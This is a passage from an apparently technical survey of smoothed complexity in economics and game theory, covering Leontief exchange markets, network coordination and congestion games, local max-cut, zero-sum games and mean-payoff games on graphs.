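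If the price of good 1 rises to 2 and the others stay at 1, the first trader's income doubles. Demand for goods 3 and 4 then rises to 4/3 and 5/3 units, exceeding the supply, while demand for goods 1 and 2 is only 0.65 and 0.7 units.

Codenotti and colleagues published the reduction in 2005, and later that year Chen and Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. Together, the two results make finding an equilibrium of a Leontief economy PPAD-hard. The correspondence also carries over older results about games, so it is NP-hard to tell whether such a market has more than one equilibrium.

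### Adding noise to the market

Huang and Teng let the adversary choose the entries of E between 0 and 1 and those of D between 0 and 2. Every entry then receives an independent error, uniform between −sigma and sigma, and any negative result becomes 0. So an entry that was zero stays zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise becomes a small positive number. In the market built from a game, each trader then owns a small amount of about half the other goods and may want some of the goods on their own side.

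Let all payoffs lie between 1 and 2, and let sigma be below 1/(8n). Huang and Teng proved that the utilities in any (epsilon/n)^2-approximate equilibrium of the noisy market, divided by their sums, form a relatively approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. The error is at most a constant times

epsilon + n^1.5·√sigma.

"Relatively" means the error is a fraction of the best available payoff. With payoffs between 1 and 2, this differs from the usual measure by at most a factor of 2. To keep the second term at 0.01 with 100 actions, sigma has to be 10^-10.

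The proof again tracks the flow of money, along with the errors. Let the prices sum to 1, and let μ be the larger of (epsilon/n)^2 and n·sigma.

1. The goods on each side have a total value of about 1/2. Each side's traders earn the value of their own goods and spend nearly all of it on the other side's goods, so neither total can be much larger than the other.
2. Each trader's utility is at most about twice the price of their good. The prices on the other side add up to about 1/2 and the payoffs lie between 1 and 2, so the bundle that gives a utility of 1 costs between about 1/2 and 1. The utilities on each side therefore add up to between about 1/2 and 1.
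3. Goods that don't sell out are cheap. The total value of unsold goods is at most about 5μ, so if more than √μ of a good remains unsold, its price is at most 5·√μ and its owner's utility is at most about 10·√μ.

An action whose good nearly sells out earns at least about 1 − √μ, while no action earns much more than 1. Up to n other actions may earn much less, but each has a weight of at most about 10·√μ. The total loss is therefore of order n·√μ, which is at most epsilon + n^1.5·√sigma. (Noise also raises the total supply of each good by up to 2n·sigma. Huang and Teng keep the limit on demand at 1, but using the actual supply changes the bound only by a constant factor.)

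Huang and Teng did not optimize their bounds, and the square root is avoidable. An action's loss is roughly its weight times the unsold share of its good. The weight is at most about twice the price, plus a term of order sigma, so the losses of all actions add up to at most about twice the value of the unsold goods, plus a term of order n·sigma. An epsilon-approximate equilibrium of the noisy market therefore gives a relatively approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order epsilon + n·sigma.

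### Approximation schemes, smoothed algorithms and Scarf's method

With sigma = 0, the lemma turns an approximation algorithm for markets into one for games. Chen, Deng and Teng had shown that n^-6-approximate Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, so finding an equilibrium of a Leontief economy to an accuracy of about n^-14 is also PPAD-hard. So unless PPAD is contained in P, no algorithm finds epsilon-approximate equilibria of Leontief economies in time polynomial in n and 1/epsilon.

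With sigma > 0, the argument against smoothed algorithms for games carries over to markets. A smoothed polynomial-time algorithm for Leontief economies would find approximate Nash equilibria of hard games and so place PPAD in RP. For a Nash equilibrium with error delta, the lemma requires a sigma of order delta^2/n^3, and the running time would still be polynomial in n and 1/delta. The conclusion also holds for Gaussian noise and for algorithms that find only sufficiently accurate approximate equilibria. (Huang and Teng set sigma to order delta/n^3, which is too large for the lemma as they state it but small enough for the bound without the square root.)

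The second conclusion covers Herbert Scarf's 1967 algorithm, the classic method for computing market equilibria. The algorithm places a fine grid over all price vectors that add up to 1 and labels each grid point with a good that has a positive price and is not in excess demand there. At least one such good exists, because the traders cannot together spend more than all the goods are worth. The algorithm moves through groups of neighbouring grid points, replacing one point at a time, until it finds a group that carries every label. Near those points, no good is in much excess demand, so the prices are an approximate equilibrium.

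Like Lemke–Howson, the method follows a path that cannot return to an earlier group, but the path may be very long. With 10 goods and price steps of 0.01, the grid has about 4.3 trillion points. Huang and Teng answered an open question by showing that noise does not make the method run in polynomial time unless PPAD is contained in RP.

### Markets that are easy without noise

In the hard markets, traders cannot replace an expensive good with a cheaper one, and their incomes depend on the prices of the goods they own.

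Removing the second feature makes Leontief markets easy. In a Fisher market, each buyer j has a fixed budget B_j, and the goods come from outside. One can then find the equilibrium by solving a single optimisation problem:

maximise the sum of B_j·ln u_j subject to Du ≤ 1.

At the optimum, B_j/u_j = d_j·p, where the price p(i) measures how much the objective would rise per extra unit of good i. Rearranging gives u_j = B_j/(d_j·p), the equilibrium condition when incomes are fixed. The problem is convex, so standard methods solve it efficiently. In an exchange market, the income B_j = e_j·p depends on the unknown prices, so this method fails. It still works if each trader owns the same share of every good, since relative incomes then don't depend on prices.

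*Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Eisenberg and Gale, who used it for linear utilities in 1959. Equilibria are also easy to compute in exchange markets with linear utilities, where a buyer values each good at a constant rate.

CES utilities lie between the linear and Leontief cases. Their elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. At an elasticity of 1/2, a 1% rise in one good's relative price lowers the relative quantity that buyers choose by about 0.5%. Leontief utilities have elasticity 0. In *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025) list exchange markets with an elasticity of at least 1/2 among the easy cases. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete for any fixed elasticity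 between 0 and 1/2. The table combines these classifications with Huang and Teng's.

| Utilities | Fisher market | Exchange market |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| CES, elasticity at least 1/2 | polynomial | polynomial |
| CES, elasticity between 0 and 1/2 | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Leontief | polynomial | PPAD-hard |
| Separable, with value falling in steps | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
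| Linear, for chores | CLS-complete | PPAD-hard |

In the fifth row, each extra unit of a good is worth less to a buyer after certain amounts, and fixed budgets no longer make equilibria easy to compute. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* that finding an equilibrium in such markets is PPAD-hard, even if demand for each good may differ from supply by up to 9%.

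Chores are tasks that people do for pay. Liu and colleagues proved the CLS result for markets with chores in November 2026. Kroer, Mehta and Nan (2026) proved it independently the same month in *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores*. CLS contains the problems in PPAD that one can also solve, perhaps slowly, by improving a candidate solution step by step.

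The theorem on Leontief markets therefore applies to economies in which buyers hardly substitute one good for another and incomes depend on the prices of specific goods. This obstacle does not arise in models where consumers have an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more. The hard markets are also enormous, twice the size of the games of Chen, Deng and Teng from which they are built.

### Constant noise

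Huang and Teng ended with two optimistic conjectures. The first was that, for every fixed epsilon, some algorithm finds an epsilon-approximate equilibrium of a Leontief economy in polynomial time. The second was that, for every fixed sigma, some algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of the noisy economy in expected polynomial time. No later paper appears to have settled either.

The bound without the square root casts doubt on the first conjecture. With sigma = 0, an epsilon-approximate market equilibrium gives a relatively approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of about 8·epsilon, regardless of the number of actions in the game. Rubinstein's lower bound for games therefore also applies to markets. If the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is true, then for some constant epsilon no polynomial-time algorithm finds epsilon-approximate equilibria of Leontief economies, and the first conjecture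 is false. Codenotti and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial approximation algorithm for markets in which each trader owns one good and wants every good in ratios below a fixed limit. It uses the same sampling idea as Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm for games.

The second conjecture is harder to judge. Huang and Teng's argument works only if n·sigma is small, because errors in the many zero entries add up. After noise, a zero entry of E averages sigma/4, so each trader in the market built from a game gains about n·sigma/2 units of other goods. With n = 500 and sigma = 0.1, this is 25 units, compared with one unit of the trader's own good. Every trader then owns a similar mixture of goods. Unless a few goods dominate the total value, all incomes are nearly equal, and the market resembles a Fisher market, where equilibria are easy to compute.

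Repeating every action many times, as Boodaghians and colleagues did for games, does not work directly here, because cutting off negative values gives the errors on zero entries a positive average. The resemblance to a Fisher market does not prove the conjecture, because an adversary could choose other base economies, such as those where each trader starts with many goods.

Nobody appears to have published a smoothed running-time bound for the other markets in the table either. For markets with values that fall in steps, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) is a possible starting point. It proves that exchange markets of this type remain PPAD-hard when buyers' bundles need only be optimal to within a constant margin and demand may differ from supply by up to 11%. An equilibrium of a noisy market is usually an approximate equilibrium of the original market in both of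 these senses. The proof assumed the PCP conjecture for PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved.

### Fair allocation under noise

Smoothed analysis has produced positive results on dividing goods without prices. Bai, Feige and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Allocations for Smoothed Utilities*, studied items that cannot be split, such as the games in a shared season ticket. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. No such allocation exists when two people want the same single item. Yet envy-free allocations existed for 71% of more than 4,300 division problems that users submitted to the website Spliddit, and for 93% of the 401 problems with at least three times as many items as people.

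In their model, an adversary chooses how much each of n people values each of m items, between 0 and 1. Each value then increases by a random amount with probability p, and otherwise stays the same. As n grows, the probability that an envy-free allocation exists tends to 1 if m is much larger than n·ln n and the expected number of increases per person, p·m, is sufficiently larger than ln n. With 100 people, ln n is about 4.6, so the expected number of increases per person can be small compared with the number of items.

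The proof gives each item whose value increased to the person with the largest increase. It divides the remaining items by a method that limits anyone's envy to the value of one item. For large m, the increases on each person's own items outweigh any envy over the remaining items. This allocation requires knowing which values increased, so Bai and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses only the final values. Letting people take turns to pick their favourite item, which works well for fully random values, can fail in this model even when p·m is as large as m^0.33.

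This theorem is mainly about whether a fair solution exists, since noise removes the rare inputs that have none. Games always have equilibria, so noise could only have helped with finding them. Cake-cutting, the division of one continuous good, is more like games, because an envy-free division always exists but is hard to compute. Bai and colleagues cite a proof by Guillaume Chèze that under smoothed utilities the complexity of finding one is polynomially bounded with high probability.

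## Coordination games on networks: pure equilibria found by better responses

Noise makes equilibria easier to find in network coordination games, where finding one is hard in the worst case. In these games a single number rises whenever any player improves their payoff, so the players can reach an equilibrium by improving one at a time.

The main example is the network coordination game, whose players are the nodes of a graph. Each edge uv has a payoff table A_uv, and when u plays strategy i and v plays strategy j, both receive A_uv(i,j). If every player has k strategies, each table has k^2 entries. Each player uses the same strategy on all their edges and earns the sum of the payoffs. The highest payoff on an edge may require its two players to choose different strategies.

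### A potential that every improvement raises

In a pure equilibrium each player uses a single strategy, without randomising, and nobody gains by switching alone. Better-response dynamics search for one by letting any player who can gain switch, until nobody can. To see why this must stop, add up the payoffs of all edges, counting each edge once:

Φ(s) = sum of A_uv(s_u, s_v) over all edges uv.

When u switches, only the payoffs on u's own edges change, and their sum is u's payoff. The potential Φ therefore rises by exactly u's gain. Since Φ rises with every move, no combination of strategies can recur. With n players and k strategies each, there are only k^n combinations, so the moves must end, and they can end only at a pure equilibrium.

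Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are all connected and each chooses X or Y. The table lists their shared payoffs, with choices in the same order as the names.

| Choices | Ann and Ben | Ann and Cleo | Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| X, Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Y, X | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Y, Y | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All three start with X.

| Move | Ann, Ben, Cleo | Payoffs of the three edges | Potential |
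|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X, X, X | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ann switches to Y | Y, X, X | 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Ben switches to Y | Y, Y, X | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Ann switches back to X | X, Y, X | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Cleo switches to Y | X, Y, Y | 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 | 2.1 |

Ben's move lowers Ann's payoff by 0.1 but raises both his own payoff and the potential by 0.2. In the last row, Ann would lose 0.9 by switching, Ben 0.8 and Cleo 0.3, so that row is a pure equilibrium.

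### Local search and the class PLS

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988 for problems of this kind. In these problems, polynomial-time procedures can produce a starting solution and, given any solution, either find a better neighbouring solution or determine that none exists. As in End-of-Line, a short description defines an enormous graph, here with arrows from each solution to its better neighbours. Many arrows may lead to the same solution, but they never form a loop, and the task is to find a solution with no outgoing arrow. Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium of a network coordination game is PLS-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

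The reduction is from local max-cut, which asks for a division of a weighted graph's nodes into two sides such that moving any single node to the other side does not increase the total weight of the edges between the sides. This is a coordination game with two strategies, in which an edge adds its weight to the payoffs of both its ends if they are on opposite sides and nothing otherwise. Better responses in this game are the steps of the FLIP algorithm, which moves one node at a time as long as the total increases.

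FLIP can take exponentially many steps, whichever improving node it moves. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Michel and Scott (2023) built a graph in layers of eight nodes, where each layer triggers the layer below to go through its whole sequence of moves three times. With 20 layers the graph has 164 nodes, and from a certain starting division the only possible run takes about 21 billion moves. The largest weight is 2^64 times the smallest. If the largest weight is 1, noise of size 0.01 overwhelms the weights in all but the top few layers, much as it removes the finest tilts of the Klee–Minty cube.

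### The smoothed bounds

Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, added independent noise to every entry of every payoff table. Their bounds depend on the noise only through its greatest density, which is 1/(2·sigma) for uniform noise between −sigma and sigma. On a complete graph, where every two players share an edge, better responses reach a pure equilibrium within

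(nk/sigma)^O(k) moves.

On an arbitrary graph the bound is

(nk)^O(k·log(nk)) / sigma.

For a fixed number of strategies, the first bound is polynomial and the second is quasi-polynomial. Both hold in expectation and with high probability, from any starting point, even if an adversary who knows the noisy payoffs chooses which player moves.

Complete and arbitrary graphs differ here because of missing edges. In worst-case analysis, a missing edge is equivalent to a table of zeros, so a complete graph can represent any other. Noise turns those zeros into small payoffs, which changes the game. The theorem for arbitrary graphs assumes noise only in the tables of existing edges, so it avoids the objection about exact zeros raised against the smoothed analysis of the simplex method.

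### Why a long run cannot consist of tiny gains

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the graph has fewer than n^2/2 edges, so the potential can rise by at most n^2. If every move raised it by at least g, there could be at most n^2/g moves.

A player's gain is a sum of some payoffs minus a sum of others. Ann's first move, for instance, gains (0.4 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.3. If we fix all but one of these payoffs, the gain lies between 0 and g only if the remaining payoff falls in an interval of width g, which has probability at most g/(2·sigma) under uniform noise.

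The order of the moves depends on the noise, so bounding the gain from one particular move isn't enough. All possible moves have to gain at least g at once, and the gain from a switch depends on what every neighbour plays. With 100 players and two strategies on a complete graph, there are about 10^32 ways to combine a switch with the other players' strategies. Adding up the probabilities that each gain is too small gives a useful bound only if g/(2·sigma) is below about 10^-32. With so many possible gains, some really are exponentially small.

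This simple count does work when each player has few neighbours. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2022), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, used it to show that, if no player has more than Δ neighbours and the graph has m edges, the expected number of moves is at most of order

k^(4Δ+6)·n·m^2/sigma.

This is polynomial when Δ is constant, however many strategies there are, and also when k is constant and Δ grows like log n. (The proof allows k^4 possible changes per edge. Once the player's switch is fixed, only the neighbour's k strategies matter, so the exponent can be Δ + 6.)

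For graphs with many edges, Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta extended an approach that Etscheid and Röglin, and later Angel and colleagues, had developed for local max-cut. They asked how likely it is that every move in a block of 2nk consecutive moves gains less than g. Each gain is a linear combination of payoffs with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, so a block defines a matrix with one row for each move and one column for each payoff. If r of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, the probability that all the gains lie between 0 and g is at most (g/(2·sigma))^r. The largest such r is the rank of the matrix.

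Suppose all n players move in the block, so that the rank is at least n − 1. There are k^n starting points and at most (nk)^(2nk) sequences of moves, so with 100 players and two strategies there are about 10^950 possible blocks. If g/(2·sigma) is 10^-10, each block consists of tiny gains with probability at most 10^-990, and the probability that at least one block does is at most about 10^-39. The smallest gain we have to allow for is now 2·sigma·10^-10 per block instead of about 2·sigma·10^-32 per move.

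**Players who do not move.** In many blocks only a few players move, and the rank may be small. The starting strategies of the other players still affect the gains, so counting them would again make the bound useless. The proof removes them in two ways.

If a player returns to an earlier strategy, one can add up the gains from that player's moves since leaving it. Ann's two moves gain 0.3 and 0.5. Her payoff with Cleo rises by 0.1 in the first and falls by 0.1 in the second. These changes cancel because Cleo does not move in between, so Cleo's strategy does not affect the total of 0.8, which comes only from Ann's edge with Ben. At least half of the returning players have linearly independent sums, which gives enough rank when most of the players who move also return.

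Other players never repeat a strategy. For each strategy of such a player, the payoffs from everyone who stays put add up to a number between −n and n. Rounding this sum to a multiple of g leaves about 2n/g possible values, far fewer than the number of strategy combinations that could produce it. Each rounded sum weakens the bound by a factor of about 1/g, so the rank has to exceed the number of these sums. On a complete graph, every player who moves has an edge to someone who stays put. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta used the random payoffs on these edges to find a stretch of moves with enough extra rank.

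On an arbitrary graph those edges may be missing, so the proof uses only the players who return. Etscheid and Röglin had shown that any long sequence contains a stretch in which at least about a 1/log(nk) fraction of the moves are repeats. The rank is smaller than the length of the stretch by a similar factor, so g must also be smaller, which puts the logarithm in the exponent of the bound.

### Reductions that preserve the noise

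An ordinary reduction may copy one input number to several places or fill in constants. The reduction from local max-cut to coordination games does both, because each edge's payoff table contains the edge's weight twice and two zeros. Independent noise on the weights therefore doesn't become independent noise on the payoffs, so a smoothed bound for coordination games doesn't directly imply one for local max-cut.

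Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta defined reductions that avoid this problem, and these reductions may use extra random numbers. A strong smoothness-preserving reduction turns independent noisy inputs into independent noisy inputs of the new problem, with a density that is at most polynomially larger, so any fast smoothed algorithm for the new problem also solves the old one. In a weak reduction, the new inputs are only linearly independent combinations of the old ones. This is enough if the proof for the new problem uses the rank of the gains, since linearly independent combinations of the new inputs are also linearly independent combinations of the old ones.

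They gave a weak reduction from coordination games with two strategies to local max-cut. A simplified version turns the example into a graph with nodes for Ann, Ben and Cleo, plus two nodes X and Y, which a heavy edge keeps on opposite sides. A player on the same side as X plays X. The weight between two players is half of what remains when their payoffs for choosing alike are subtracted from their payoffs for choosing differently. For Ann and Ben it is (0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3)/2 = 0.4, and the other two weights are 0.2 and 0.1. Each player also has an edge to X or Y, whichever strategy would earn less if the neighbours chose theirs by tossing fair coins. Ann has an edge of weight 0.3 to Y, and Ben and Cleo have edges of weight 0.5 and 0.2 to X. The total weight between the two sides, not counting the heavy edge, is always the potential minus 0.5, so the two problems have the same solutions.

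The reduction also improves the bound. For two strategies on a complete graph, the direct proof gives a bound of about n^39·sigma^-24 moves. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) proves a bound of order n^7.83/sigma for FLIP on complete graphs, and the reduction gives the same dependence on n for these games.

For arbitrary graphs, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, lowered the exponent of FLIP's bound from order log n to order √(log n). They showed that an analysis using only unbroken stretches of moves must lose a factor of log n in the rank, so they also deleted some moves from within a stretch.

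With more than two strategies, the reduction uses a node for every pair of player and strategy. A player who changes strategy moves two nodes at once, one out of a side and another into it. The corresponding problem asks for a division that no move of one or two nodes improves, and in 2018 no smoothed bound for it existed. Viera (2022), in *Smoothed Complexity of Network Coordination Games*, reported several unsuccessful attempts to prove a quasi-polynomial bound. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothed Complexity of SWAP in Local Graph Partitioning*, proved a bound of n^O((log n)^10)/sigma for complete graphs, provided the algorithm never moves two nodes when moving just one of them would be better. Their proof also uses the rank of the gains. Together with the reduction, this bound should give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for coordination games on complete graphs even when the number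 of strategies grows with the game.

| Nodes moved at once | Graph | Smoothed number of moves in local max-cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | complete | at most n^7.83/sigma |
| 1 | any | at most n^O(√(log n))/sigma |
| 1 | at most Δ neighbours per node | at most 2^Δ·n·m^2/sigma |
| 2 | complete | at most n^O((log n)^10)/sigma |
| up to 3 | specially built | can reach 2^Ω(√n) |

The last row shows that a potential does not guarantee a fast smoothed algorithm. Michel and Scott built graphs on which moving up to three nodes at a time can take 2^Ω(√n) steps, even when the weights and the starting division are uniformly random. Sums and differences of q random weights come exponentially close to every value between −q/5 and q/5, so the construction can control the gains very precisely. Its long runs include moves of three nodes where moving one alone would gain more. A rule that always takes the largest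 gain would avoid these runs, but it is not known whether that rule is fast under noise.

### Congestion games

Robert Rosenthal found a similar potential in 1973 for congestion games, where each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads of a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. The potential is the sum, over all resources, of the resource's cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number. If a road takes 2, 3 and 5 minutes with one, two and three drivers, it contributes 10 when three drivers use it. If one of them leaves, the contribution falls by 5, the time that driver spent on the road. A switch that saves a player time therefore lowers the potential by the same amount, so every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, although finding one is PLS-complete.

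Giannakopoulos and colleagues put noise on the costs and assumed that a player who switches changes at most B resources. The gain then depends only on the numbers of users of those B resources, so there are at most n^B possible gains for each switch, and the single-move argument works. With m resources and at most k strategies per player, the expected number of moves is at most of order

n^(B+3)·k^2·m^2/sigma.

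This is polynomial for constant B, although the problem remains PLS-complete in the worst case under this restriction.

In a road network, a player may have exponentially many routes to choose from. The result requires that each player has only polynomially many routes that could ever be their best, each with at most a constant number of roads. Players who always switch to their current shortest route then reach an equilibrium in smoothed polynomial time. The condition suits short trips with few sensible detours, but it excludes routes that get longer as the network grows. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) avoids such restrictions for approximate equilibria, with an algorithm whose smoothed running time is polynomial in both the game's size and 1/epsilon.

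Giannakopoulos and colleagues also covered party affiliation games, in which players choose between two parties and want to be with their friends and apart from their enemies. These games are a form of local max-cut. So are hedonic games in which players form groups and any two players value each other's company equally, except that the cut can have more than two sides. In both games, better responses take smoothed polynomial time if nobody has more than about log n neighbours.

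### Why mixed equilibria stay hard

The hardness results for bimatrix games concern games without a potential function. In matching pennies, for example, better responses cycle forever. No quantity increases steadily along the path of the Lemke–Howson algorithm either, so one cannot bound the path's length by dividing the total gain by the gain per step.

Approximate equilibria are also easier to find in network coordination games than in bimatrix games. If players switch only when they gain more than epsilon, each move raises the potential by more than epsilon. With 100 players and an epsilon of 0.01, there are fewer than 990,000 moves, even without noise. Chen, Deng and Teng's argument against smoothed algorithms therefore cannot apply here. Easy approximation alone was not enough to make bimatrix games easy under constant noise, but for coordination games the bound on blocks of moves supplies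 the rest of the argument.

With two players, finding a pure equilibrium of a coordination game is trivial, because the strategies that give the largest entry of the shared payoff table form one. The difficulty comes from having many players, each of whom must use the same strategy with all their neighbours.

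## Zero-sum games: matrix games, discounted games and mean-payoff games

Zero-sum games such as matching pennies lack the potential function that makes coordination games tractable, but their equilibria are still easy to compute because a zero-sum matrix game can be written as a linear program. For matrix games, smoothed analysis can therefore only explain why particular methods are fast, as it did for the simplex method. For zero-sum games played over many rounds on a graph, polynomial smoothed bounds came before the first polynomial-time algorithm, which appeared in November 2026.

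### Rock-paper-scissors as a linear program

Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gets 1 from the loser. The row player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x1, x2 and x3 and wants the largest payoff v that is guaranteed against every reply:

maximise v subject to x2 − x3 ≥ v, x3 − x1 ≥ v, x1 − x2 ≥ v,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The three constraints give the payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. Their left sides add up to 0, so v cannot exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if all three probabilities are 1/3. The column player solves a matching program, the smallest loss that no row can push higher. By von Neumann's theorem both programs have the same optimal value, and their solutions form an equilibrium.

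Independent noise on both payoff matrices, A and B, would turn the game into a general bimatrix game, so the noise must go on A alone, with B set to −A. In rock-paper-scissors, if the noise raises the row player's payoff for rock against scissors from 1 to 1.2, the row player's equilibrium probabilities for rock, paper and scissors become 0.313, 0.354 and 0.333, and the value of the game becomes 0.021. The row player plays rock less often because the column player plays scissors less often.

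Spielman and Teng's theorem does not apply directly to this program. Once all payoffs are positive, one can write the column player's program as

maximise q1 + … + qm subject to Aq ≤ 1, q ≥ 0,

where q is the column player's strategy divided by the loss. The theorem needs noise on the right-hand side too, but here every entry of it is exactly 1, as Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, point out. The fixed 1s are the lesser obstacle, since the core of the simplex proof also sets every entry of b to 1. But the constraints q ≥ 0 carry no noise either, and perturbing them would allow negative probabilities.

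### Gradient methods

Anagnostides and Sandholm knew of no earlier smoothed analysis of zero-sum games in this model. They studied gradient methods, in which each player repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that currently earn more. Each step takes little computation and memory, which matters in games too large for linear programming software. The simplest version does not settle at an equilibrium. Optimistic versions correct for this by predicting the next gradient, and extra-gradient versions take a trial step and then use the gradient at that point.

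The duality gap of a strategy pair is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating, so a gap of at most epsilon makes the pair an epsilon-approximate equilibrium. The usual bounds on the number of steps needed to reach such a gap grow like a power of 1/epsilon. With a bound of about 1/epsilon, a gap of 10^-9 can take a billion steps. Other bounds grow like log(1/epsilon), so replacing epsilon by epsilon^2 only doubles them, but they contain a factor that can be exponential in the input size.

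That factor depends on the largest κ for which

duality gap ≥ κ × distance to the equilibrium

holds for every strategy pair. When κ is large, a pair far from the equilibrium leaves the players a lot to gain, so each step removes a sizeable fraction of the remaining distance. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that κ can be tiny even with three actions each. Let A have h, 2h and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with h = 10^-6. In equilibrium both players choose the first action with probability close to 2/3 and the second with probability close to 1/3. Suppose instead that the row player always chooses the third action and the column player the first. The row player could gain 10^-6 by switching and the column player nothing, yet both strategies are far from the equilibrium.

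Such a game needs two payoffs that are tiny compared with the third, and noise rarely leaves payoffs like that. With Gaussian errors of size sigma on A, κ is at least a polynomial in sigma and 1/(nm) with high probability, where n and m are the players' numbers of actions. Optimistic gradient, extra-gradient and a method based on Nesterov's smoothing technique then need at most

poly(n, m, 1/sigma) · log(1/epsilon) steps.

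The theorem does not cover the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which rescales each probability by a factor that depends on the action's payoff. The known worst-case analysis of that method gives an exponential bound even when κ is good.

The bound on κ also implies that, with high probability, a strategy pair with gap epsilon in a noisy zero-sum game is within epsilon·poly(n, m, 1/sigma) of the exact equilibrium. In general, an approximate equilibrium may be far from every exact one.

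### Games on graphs

In a discounted or mean-payoff game, a token moves along the edges of a directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one of two players, Max or Min, and the owner of the current vertex chooses the next edge. Every edge has a payoff, which Min pays to Max. In the discounted game, the payoff in round t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and Max tries to maximize the sum. In the mean-payoff game, Max tries to maximize the long-run average payoff per round. In a deterministic game, the chosen edge alone determines the next vertex, and both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same edge at the same vertex. Such a strategy is called a policy.

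The following game has two vertices, with A belonging to Min and B to Max.

| Edge | Chosen by | Payoff to Max |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | Min | 2 |
| A → B | Min | 0 |
| B → A | Max | 5 |
| B → B | Max | 1 |

If Min stays at A, Max gets 2 per round. If Min moves to B, Max moves straight back, and the payoffs alternate between 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, so Min should stay in the mean-payoff game. With γ = 0.5, Min pays a discounted total of 4 by staying and only 3.33 by moving, because the payment of 5 comes a round later. Min's best policy switches from moving to staying as γ rises past 2/3.

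Policy iteration finds the best policies by local improvement. When improving Min's policy, each round computes Max's best reply and the resulting values, then switches every Min vertex to the edge with the lowest payoff plus discounted next value. It stops when no switch helps. Switching all improvable vertices at once is called Howard's rule, after Ronald Howard, who introduced policy iteration for one-player problems in 1960.

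Let γ = 0.9 and suppose Min's initial strategy is to move from A to B. The values are then 23.68 at A and 26.32 at B. Staying at A for one round first would give 2 + 0.9 × 23.68 = 23.32, which is less than 23.68, so Min switches to staying. The values fall to 20 at A and 23 at B. Moving would now give 0.9 × 23 = 20.7, which is more than 20, so the method stops.

The similarity to the simplex method is exact for one player. Such a problem is a linear program whose vertices correspond to policies, and switching one vertex of the graph at a time is a pivot. Like the simplex method, policy iteration is fast on benchmarks and exponential on specially built inputs. With n vertices and m edges, it takes at most

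6m/(1 − γ) · ln(n/(1 − γ)) rounds,

which is 719 for the example and polynomial as long as γ is not too close to 1. For mean-payoff games, γ may have to be exponentially close to 1 before the discounted game has the same best policies.

### A withdrawn proof

In 2011 Boros, Elbassioni and four co-authors claimed that mean-payoff games can be solved in smoothed polynomial time. They withdrew the two-player claim in the 2018 journal version. In *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024), Loff and Skomra explain what went wrong.

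If all payoffs but one are fixed, the game's value is a piecewise linear function of the remaining payoff, with bends where the optimal policies change. If there are few bends, noise is unlikely to put the payoff close to one of them. One can then round the payoffs to a few digits without changing the optimal policies, and solve the rounded game with an algorithm that is fast when payoffs have few digits.

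When a single player seeks a cycle of lowest average payoff, the value is the minimum of the cycles' averages. As a function of the free edge's payoff, the average of a cycle of k edges is a line of slope 1/k if the cycle contains that edge, and a flat line otherwise. The minimum of these lines can only become flatter as that payoff rises, so it has at most n bends.

This limit does not hold with two players. In the example, let w be the payoff of the edge from B to A. The mean-payoff value at A is then min(2, max(1, w/2)). It stays at 1 until w = 2, rises to 2 at w = 4 and is constant after that, so its slope increases and then decreases. Loff and Skomra gave a game in which the slope rises and falls so often that the number of bends is exponential in n. Random payoffs may usually produce few bends, but Loff and Skomra could not prove this and used a different approach.

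### Loff and Skomra's condition number

Their theorem covers games on ergodic graphs, in which Min cannot keep the token inside one region while Max can keep it inside another, separate one. The value is then the same from every starting vertex. Call it λ. One can also assign a number u_i to each vertex i so that

λ + u_i = the best of r_ij + u_j over all edges from i to j,

where r_ij is the edge's payoff and "best" means largest for Max and smallest for Min. The edges that attain the best value form optimal policies. Every other edge misses by a margin of |r_ij − λ + u_j − u_i|, and the condition number Δ is the largest |r_ij − λ| divided by the smallest nonzero margin.

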